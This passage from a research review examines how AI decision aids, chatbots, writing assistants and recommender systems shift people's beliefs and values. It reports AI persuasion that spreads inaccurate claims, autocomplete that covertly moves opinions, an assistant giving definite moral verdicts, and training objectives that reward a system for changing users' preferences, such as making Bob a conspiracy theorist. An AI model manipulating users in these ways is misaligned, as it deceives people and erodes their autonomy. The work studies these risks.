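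Both of those decisions became more cautious after the team, which had planned to take no action, saw a high score. The pattern was similar in the larger trial in the same county, where access to the tool made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to drop low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may have become more concerned about missing a child in danger, which would be a weight effect. But caseworkers may simply have taken a high score as evidence that the child was in more danger, which would be an information effect.

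The field studies therefore make it unlikely that a risk score will quickly and completely replace a professional's priorities. They don't rule out smaller changes in how professionals weigh those priorities, because they generally recorded decisions without measuring beliefs. In the loan experiment, the score lowered people's estimates of risk but rejections barely changed, so anyone looking only at decisions would have concluded that the score had little effect. Decisions in a court or welfare office could be misleading in the same way if a score corrected officials' exaggerated fears but also made them more cautious.

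The caseworkers were also well placed to resist the decision aid's influence. They knew the families' circumstances, discussed each case with colleagues, and had formed a view before they saw the aid's output, which was only a number. Trainees who learn the work from an AI would have less experience to weigh against its judgments, and would see those judgments before they had formed many of their own.

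### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested for a carry-over with a fictitious disease. Participants looked at images of tissue samples and had to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells than light, or, for half of them, more light cells than dark. They practised until they could apply the rule, and then some received suggestions from what they believed was an AI.

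The AI's suggestions were right except for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which it always called positive when they should have been negative. In the second experiment, with 199 people, one group classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while the other group worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, with 197 people, half the participants worked alone before using the AI, to test whether this order would protect them. The table gives the error rates for the samples that the AI misclassified.

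| Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped working with it. Participants who first worked alone classified these samples almost perfectly, but began to get them wrong as soon as the AI appeared. About 81% of people in the third experiment noticed that the AI made errors, so noticing was not enough to prevent the mistake.

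Vicente and Matute suggest that people who had relied on the AI may have been slow to start paying attention again, or may have learned a new criterion from it. The other error rates favour the second explanation, that these people had become too ready to call samples positive. Samples with 60% dark cells are as hard to judge as samples with 40%, so inattentive people should have made mistakes on both, but people who had used the AI misclassified only 1–2% of the 60% samples in the unaided phase. They also leaned towards the AI's answer on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule did not cover. In the second experiment, they gave that answer for an average of 2.9 of 5 such samples, compared with 2.2 in the group that had always worked alone.

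These participants inherited a classification error rather than a value. The instructions defined which samples were positive, and nothing in the task made one kind of mistake worse than the other. But the error was a shifted cutoff, which is also what a doctor would learn from the 5% system. The experiment shows that people can learn such a cutoff from a machine's classifications and keep applying it without the machine, even when it contradicts a rule they know. It does not show that the habit would last, because the unaided phase came immediately after the aided one.

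In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and back to people. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. "More sad" was the correct answer for half the sets, but the participants chose it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The network amplified the bias because the participants' answers were inconsistent, and favouring the more common answer helped it predict them.

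A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each one they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their mind. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they encountered the network, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last. The participants had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces, and answering before they saw its choice did not prevent this.

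People who saw answers from other humans showed no such change, partly because those answers were less biased. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, participants still became more biased, but the figure for the last block was only 55.3%. People seem to learn more from a machine when they know it is one, perhaps because they expect it to be better at the task.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average error in that direction from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm made their independent estimates more accurate. The participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

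In the third task, which involved a social judgment, participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterward, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the rate fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

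The first two tasks measured perception, and both had correct answers. The third came closer to measuring a social attitude, but participants still judged who was likely to hold a job, not who ought to. Someone could come to expect financial managers to be white men and remain just as committed to fair hiring. The changed expectation might still affect whom that person hired, so this kind of information effect can do harm without changing anyone's values. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long the effects last.

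Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, found that AI advice can also reverse a social bias. In four experiments, 782 people chose words to describe the character of strangers from their photographs. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, while those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their original bias. However, participants could see the recommendations as they chose, so this was influence during use, not an effect that carried over to later choices made without the AI.

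### Losing a skill

Using an AI can also leave people worse at a task without teaching them anything. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations done without the AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an interview carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop was especially notable because every doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

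This would be a different kind of carry-over from the one in Vicente and Matute's experiments, where participants repeated a particular mistake the AI had made. The Polish doctors had worked with an aid that pointed out growths, and they seem to have become worse at finding growths themselves. The figures contain no evidence that they had adopted a view about how bad it is to miss one.

It is also uncertain how much of the decline the AI caused. The study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the results. Another group, Okumura and colleagues, reported results that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called "a reassuring signal".

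A Norwegian trial followed the same 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 of their colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
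| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Their detection rate afterwards was higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. The trial found neither a lasting loss of skill nor a lasting improvement in detection without the AI, but with only 13 doctors, some of whom performed few examinations in the last phase, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

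## Persuasion by chatbots and writing assistants

The decision aids in these experiments mostly gave people a number, a label or a suggested answer. A chatbot can also give arguments for its answer, and a writing assistant can insert an argument into someone's sentence before they have thought of one. People who debate a chatbot can tell that it is presenting one side and can object, but they may not notice an argument that autocomplete adds to their own sentence.

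Researchers usually measure the influence of chatbots and writing assistants by asking people how much they agree with a policy. People may agree more because they learned new information, because they now give some considerations more weight, or both. Most of the experiments recorded only the change in agreement, so any conclusion about whether people's values changed has to rely on what the AI wrote and what people already knew.

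### Chatbots that argue openly

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on open argument, which involved 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for the statement, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Agreement typically rose 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and 15.2 points more among people who had disagreed at first. Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that conversations with AI can also shift voters' preferences.

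Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. *Moral reframing*, which argues for a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the bare instruction. So did *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

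This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasiveness rather than a cause of it, since telling a model to invent information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

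The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a user's mind the most. Sending the top-rated reply made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. The training objective rewarded changing users' minds and neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, so nothing in it prevented this drop.

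Factual claims worked well, which suggests that these effects came largely from information, some of it false. Moral reframing argues from the listener's existing values without trying to change them, so its weak results do not show that values are hard to change.

Accurate facts could still change how people weigh a policy's effects. Suppose a chatbot arguing for a tax rise gives someone 20 facts about hospital waiting times and none about household budgets. A person who already knew most of these facts would learn little, but might come to see waiting times as the main thing at stake.

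### Competing with expert persuaders

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table gives the results for political opinions, relative to a chat about something non-political.

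| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they achieved | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

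Participants were poor judges of whether the claims were true. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. A doctor learning from a chatbot may know more about the subject than these participants, but would still have trouble checking 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

The coaching is a rare case of experts studying how an AI argues. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have become more persuasive.

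The debaters apparently picked up the AI's most visible habit but gained little from it. Extra practice could also explain the change, since no uncoached debaters returned for comparison. The habit suits a system whose task is to win agreement. A debater who also wanted listeners to understand the issue might make fewer claims and explain each one properly. The transcripts and scores are not enough to show whether coaching made the debaters care less about whether listeners understood.

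### How long the effects last

A month after the first of the UK experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings in September 2026 from 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI had initially moved these people by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

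Effects on behaviour faded too. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

This does not look like a lasting change in values. People who had come to care more about poor children, for example, would probably have given more the second time too. More likely, they forgot what they had read, or other news and arguments outweighed it. But the median political conversation lasted 14 minutes, and someone who learns a profession from an AI might hear the same priorities every working day. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or add to it.

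### Biased autocomplete

Writing assistants don't need to hold anyone's attention for a debate. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

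In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another wrote with autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which the writer could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without assistance. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone for their opinion of standardised tests, mixing in questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

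People who used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Because they chose not to accept any, they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their opinions, but the result makes it unlikely that pasting in the AI's words was the only cause.

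Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. If people had only learned new facts from the AI, the list should have worked about as well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. Attention may also have contributed, because people can skim a list once and forget it, while suggestions keep appearing where they are looking.

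The second experiment tested 1,097 people on four other topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinions changed. Opinions moved towards the positions the AI suggested in the groups that used it, but not in the control group.

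About three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither group's views shifted less than those of participants who received no warning.

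The researchers were surprised that the warning failed, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. It may have failed because it described the assistant in general and left writers to work out which of their thoughts had come from it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear beside the biased suggestion. The result also gives reason to doubt that showing users an AI's values would be enough to protect them.

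These changes fit the definition of value drift in one respect, because people neither chose nor noticed them. It is less clear whether they were weight effects or whether they lasted. When one participant began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who accepted this might have acquired a belief about American law, or might already have known the legal argument and begun to give cruelty more weight after writing about it.

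The experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause of the effect. Williams-Ceci mentions several possibilities, including rationalisation, in which people adjust their opinions to fit what they have written. Another is that writing about one side of an issue makes that side easier to remember. In that case, the effect might disappear once people thought of other considerations. The researchers measured only the short-term effect.

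### How suggestions replace a writer's own ideas

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined what happens while people write with such an assistant. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using autocomplete that leaned either for or against. Immediately afterwards, they replayed each session to the writer, pausing at important moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

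People normally start writing by searching their own memory. The participants began this way, but a suggestion appeared whenever they paused for about two seconds, often before they had finished a thought. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They began judging whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. This took less effort, and many accepted anything that did not contradict their views. They then reworded it or added an example from their own lives, which made the idea feel like theirs.

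One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting harms, such as fake news and harassment, and the participant accepted them because "they weren't wrong". The participant agreed with each suggestion separately and ended up with a more negative essay than intended, though nothing in this account suggests that they learned a new fact. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

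Even suggestions that people rejected could influence what they wrote about. One participant who disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media wrote counterarguments to it, so the essay gave the participant's own opinion on a subject that the suggestions had influenced.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Reading and judging the suggestions presumably used up much of the time they saved. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about benefits such as keeping in touch with friends. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

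Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of including that topic in their essay. When the researchers counted only words that participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the person was already writing. Someone who had started a paragraph about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. The difference between the positive and critical groups in the earlier experiment is better evidence, because those participants had the same task but different assistants.

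The same process could affect a junior doctor who uses an assistant to write up her reasons for treating patients. If it often suggests a sentence about the danger of missing a disease and seldom suggests one about side effects, she might already know and agree with everything it suggests. But after several hundred notes, she might think of missed diagnoses first with each patient and start treating patients at a lower risk of disease. That would be a weight effect produced entirely by true statements. The essay writers completed only one short task, so the study shows how such a habit might begin, but not that it forms.

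### Advice about right and wrong

Moral advice tests values more directly, because an experimenter can hold most of the facts of a case constant. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues gave people advice from ChatGPT on the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several others. People's judgments moved towards the advice. But few people face such a choice, and the participants read a prepared text instead of talking to a chatbot.

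*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. The researchers had GPT-4o write four sentences in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the money. They showed each of 189 people one kind of advice on six such dilemmas, and said it came from either ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

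People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read the generous advice. The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out an experimental chatbot and then answered the dilemma again while seeing its advice. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless advice during the trial period. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance. Participants rated this version far lower, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers just as much. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average. Some of that change may be ordinary variation from answering a question twice, and the researchers had chosen two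 dilemmas for which the advice had already swayed people in the first study.

The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer to it if it seems good enough. This worries them because people who defer to moral advice do not develop their own understanding, unlike people who change their minds after considering the reasons.

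Other researchers disagree about whether reasons matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also reports that advice did not need an argument to influence people. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), advice with reasons influenced moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people, while unexplained advice had less effect. In interviews, many participants who had seen the reasons described the AI as intellectually superior, citing its knowledge of human ethics and its lack of emotional bias. If they believed this, they may have been partly deferring to the AI even when they changed their minds after reading its reasons.

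People can follow an AI's advice even when they trust humans more. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules instead of the greatest overall benefit.

A bare recommendation to sell the laptop online contains no facts about the laptop or the uncle, so a change of answer after reading it looks more like a weight effect than any result from the political experiments does. But people might treat the recommendation as evidence of what most others would consider acceptable. And a participant who decides that this man may break his promise may not care any less about promises in general. In the first two studies, Landes and colleagues asked only about dilemmas on which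 people had just read advice. A change in values should also affect people's answers to a dilemma the AI hadn't discussed, such as whether to skip a friend's birthday party for a concert.

### When nobody tells the AI to take a side

In almost all of these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to defend a position. This was a sensible way to test whether and how AI can influence people. The results are weaker evidence of how much an ordinary assistant influences them, because an assistant without such instructions would probably lean less strongly and less consistently. But people use ordinary assistants far more often than they take part in experiments, and they have less reason to look for a bias that nobody intended.

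The effects of small leanings are also hard to detect. Suppose an ordinary assistant leaned a tenth as strongly as the one in the autocomplete experiments and moved opinions a tenth as far, by 0.05 points on the five-point scale. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, compared with about 90 for a shift of half a point. A small experiment that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence against an influence that could matter across millions of users.

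A different difficulty is that an experiment that asks about a single issue can't distinguish a change in values from a change of opinion on that issue. Someone who begins to give liberty more weight should change their mind about several things, perhaps bail, quarantine and police surveillance, whereas someone who has heard a good argument about bail might change their mind only about bail.

Some evidence comes from systems that were not assigned a side to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues (2024) and by Yousefi and Madsen as evidence that ordinary political exchanges with chatbots can shift people's views. *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) found that autocomplete drew Indian writers towards Western ways of writing. Bhat and colleagues cite the paper when they note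 that language models often reflect dominant American values from their training data. The change in style doesn't show that the writers' values changed, since an Indian writer might accept a Western phrase just to save time. But it suggests that an assistant can push writers in a consistent direction even when nobody has told it to.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for users who handed over moral judgments to the AI, which they call *value judgment distortion potential*. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask the AI whether they are a good person, while in a severe case they might say that they trust only its ethical guidance. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations are severe cases. The researchers also studied patterns in 7,883 conversations they had classified as moderate or severe.

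Most of these users wanted a verdict on someone in their lives, their own behaviour or a relationship, and asked questions such as "am I wrong". Claude often gave a definite judgment, such as that a partner was manipulative, instead of helping them work out what they valued. Users rarely pushed back. The researchers use the word "potential" because they usually could not tell what a person valued beforehand. Someone who asks for a verdict may already have reached the same one, and deferring to an adviser can be reasonable.

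These conversations also differ from professional training because the users knew they were asking for a moral judgment. A doctor who asks an AI whether a patient needs treatment may think she is asking only about medicine.

Users seemed to like this kind of help. In a separate set of conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which developers use during training to score an assistant's possible answers. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to answers that left less of the judgment to the user. A company that trains its assistant on such scores could unintentionally reward it for making people's value judgments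 for them.

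## Recommender systems and the incentive to change preferences

Training that rewards an assistant for pleasing its users can also reward it for changing what they want, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Recommender systems are the clearest examples. Researchers have measured how these systems affect people's opinions in ordinary use, in one case over seven weeks.

### How a system can gain by changing people

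Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximise viewing time. One user with broad tastes and little patience watches for 30 minutes a day, but would watch for 90 if she became devoted to long series about unsolved crimes. In training, the recommender tries different sequences of videos on many people and repeats the ones that lead to more viewing. If a few crime videos in the first week tend to lead to many more hours later, it will learn to show them, whether they reveal an interest the person already had or create a new one, and its developers might never find out which. It can learn this without a plan to change her or any representation of what a taste is.

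*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about an assistant. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging good habits. The assistant therefore supports her when she goes back to fast food. Alice ends up satisfied, although she might have been horrified to learn at the start what would happen.

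Preferences can also change when nothing rewards the system for changing them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people's behaviour shapes their preferences as well as the other way round. A recommender that keeps offering archery videos to someone who clicked on one out of curiosity can therefore change that person's preferences by accident. Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on cases where the change also raises the system's score.

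### A model in which preferences can change

Their model adapts the *Markov decision process*, a standard description of how a system makes a series of decisions. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a reward function gives the result a score. In the standard version the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's current state of mind, so their model has five parts:

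- S, the possible states of the world, such as which videos are available;
- Θ, the person's possible *cognitive states*, which include anything that affects how they would judge the system's actions;
- A, the actions the system can take;
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action;
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ.

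The fourth part allows the system to affect the person. Carroll and colleagues say that a system *influences* someone if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. The definition includes side effects and does not require intent.

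A cognitive state can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so the model does not separate information effects from weight effects. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief generally should not count as a change in the reward function, but the methods developers use to learn preferences from behaviour tend to mix the two.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and not showing them returns him to his original state. The table gives his score for each action.

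| Bob's preferences | Show conspiracy content | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Altered | +100 | −100 |

A recommender that earns clicks as they happen is, in effect, scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective:

maximise the expected sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t.

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action and θₜ is Bob's cognitive state at step t. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences. Each later one scores +100 because his preferences have changed. Over H steps, always showing him these videos scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while always leaving him alone scores 10H. Showing him the videos therefore scores higher when H is greater than 200/90, or about 2.2.

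| Number of steps | Always show the content | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Ten steps of this would score −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his altered ones. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to decide which preferences count.

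Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The initial loss of reward can be arbitrarily large, because the gains over a long enough future will outweigh it.

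One objection is that the numbers are arbitrary. If Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his first score should be −10,000. But the altered Bob could exaggerate just as easily, and the model doesn't establish that a point means the same to both of them. The example shows that a reasonable-looking objective can reward unwanted influence, but not how often this happens.

We also cannot tell from the scores alone whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would approve of changing Diana but object to changing Bob. To tell the two cases apart, we need some account of which changes are legitimate.

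### Freezing someone's preferences

One remedy is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start, but this can give the system an incentive to keep those preferences in place, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. The remedy works if Bob begins with his original preferences, because the best policy is then to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he lost interest, the system would gain by drawing him back in. Asking him again every year might not help, because the system would have kept him in a state where he gave the same answer.

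They suggest that a therapy chatbot could have the same fault. If a patient approved of unhealthy ways of thinking when the developers recorded his preferences, the chatbot might encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Similarly, a tutor scored only by the opinions a junior doctor held on her first day would not be rewarded for helping her improve them.

Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences does not always prevent it from changing those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he would dislike the life. An assistant scored by that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Under his new preferences, every later step would score −10, but the assistant's objective would not include those scores.

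### Eight objectives and their problems

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including these two. The objectives differ in whose preferences count or in how freely the system may act on them.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward changing them |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even with only one step |
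| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Can freeze them, or lead to a life the person comes to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot aim to improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often leaves the system little or nothing to do |
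| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Every objective either permitted influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful in some of the examples. The comparison covers only eight objectives and a few simple cases, so it doesn't prove that a better objective is impossible. But the researchers assumed that the system knew everyone's possible preferences and how they would change. Real developers don't know this, so their task is harder.

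A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since that takes three steps to pay off, but it can still learn harmful influence that pays off at once. Clickbait gets an immediate click and leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason why YouTube explored longer planning. They also note that a system cannot learn any form of influence that takes more steps than it plans for, and their examples are manipulating someone's preferences and teaching them a complex concept. A limit strict enough to prevent the manipulation could therefore also prevent the teaching.

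ParetoUD, one of the researchers' own proposals, is the most interesting for teaching. It allows a policy only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. It then excludes any policy if another permitted policy is better under one set and no worse under the others. For Bob, this leaves only inaction. A medical tutor might be allowed to do more. A doctor who treats at 5% and one who treats at 20% would both benefit from knowing which signs predict a disease, so the tutor could teach those signs. It could not use lessons that moved a student from one threshold to the other, because the move would be a loss by one of the two standards. To follow this rule, however, the tutor's developers would have to separate the signs from the threshold, which a set of cases labelled "needs treatment" does not do.

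### What real feeds promote

Real feeds may plan less far ahead than the system in Bob's example. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction to each one, such as a reply or a pause of at least two minutes. This is closer to looking one step ahead than to planning over weeks. But platforms also test which version of an algorithm keeps users coming back. A version that made people's tastes more profitable could do best in such a test, even if it ranked each post separately.

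Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm promoted with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest posts from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the posts without knowing which list each came from. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made users feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Yet users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

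The researchers then simulated a feed of the posts users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's existing views. Asking people what they want may therefore reduce anger and hostility but make lock-in more likely.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X and had a language model identify which of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and obedience to rules, each post in their feeds expressed. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the correlation for Republicans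 was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts because they object to them. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so an angry reply could lead it to show the user more posts like the one that provoked it. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally. If it is correct, a weight that engineers chose to predict engagement also affects how often people see posts about tradition or caring. Neither study shows that the feed changed anyone's own values.

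### Experiments that changed people's feeds

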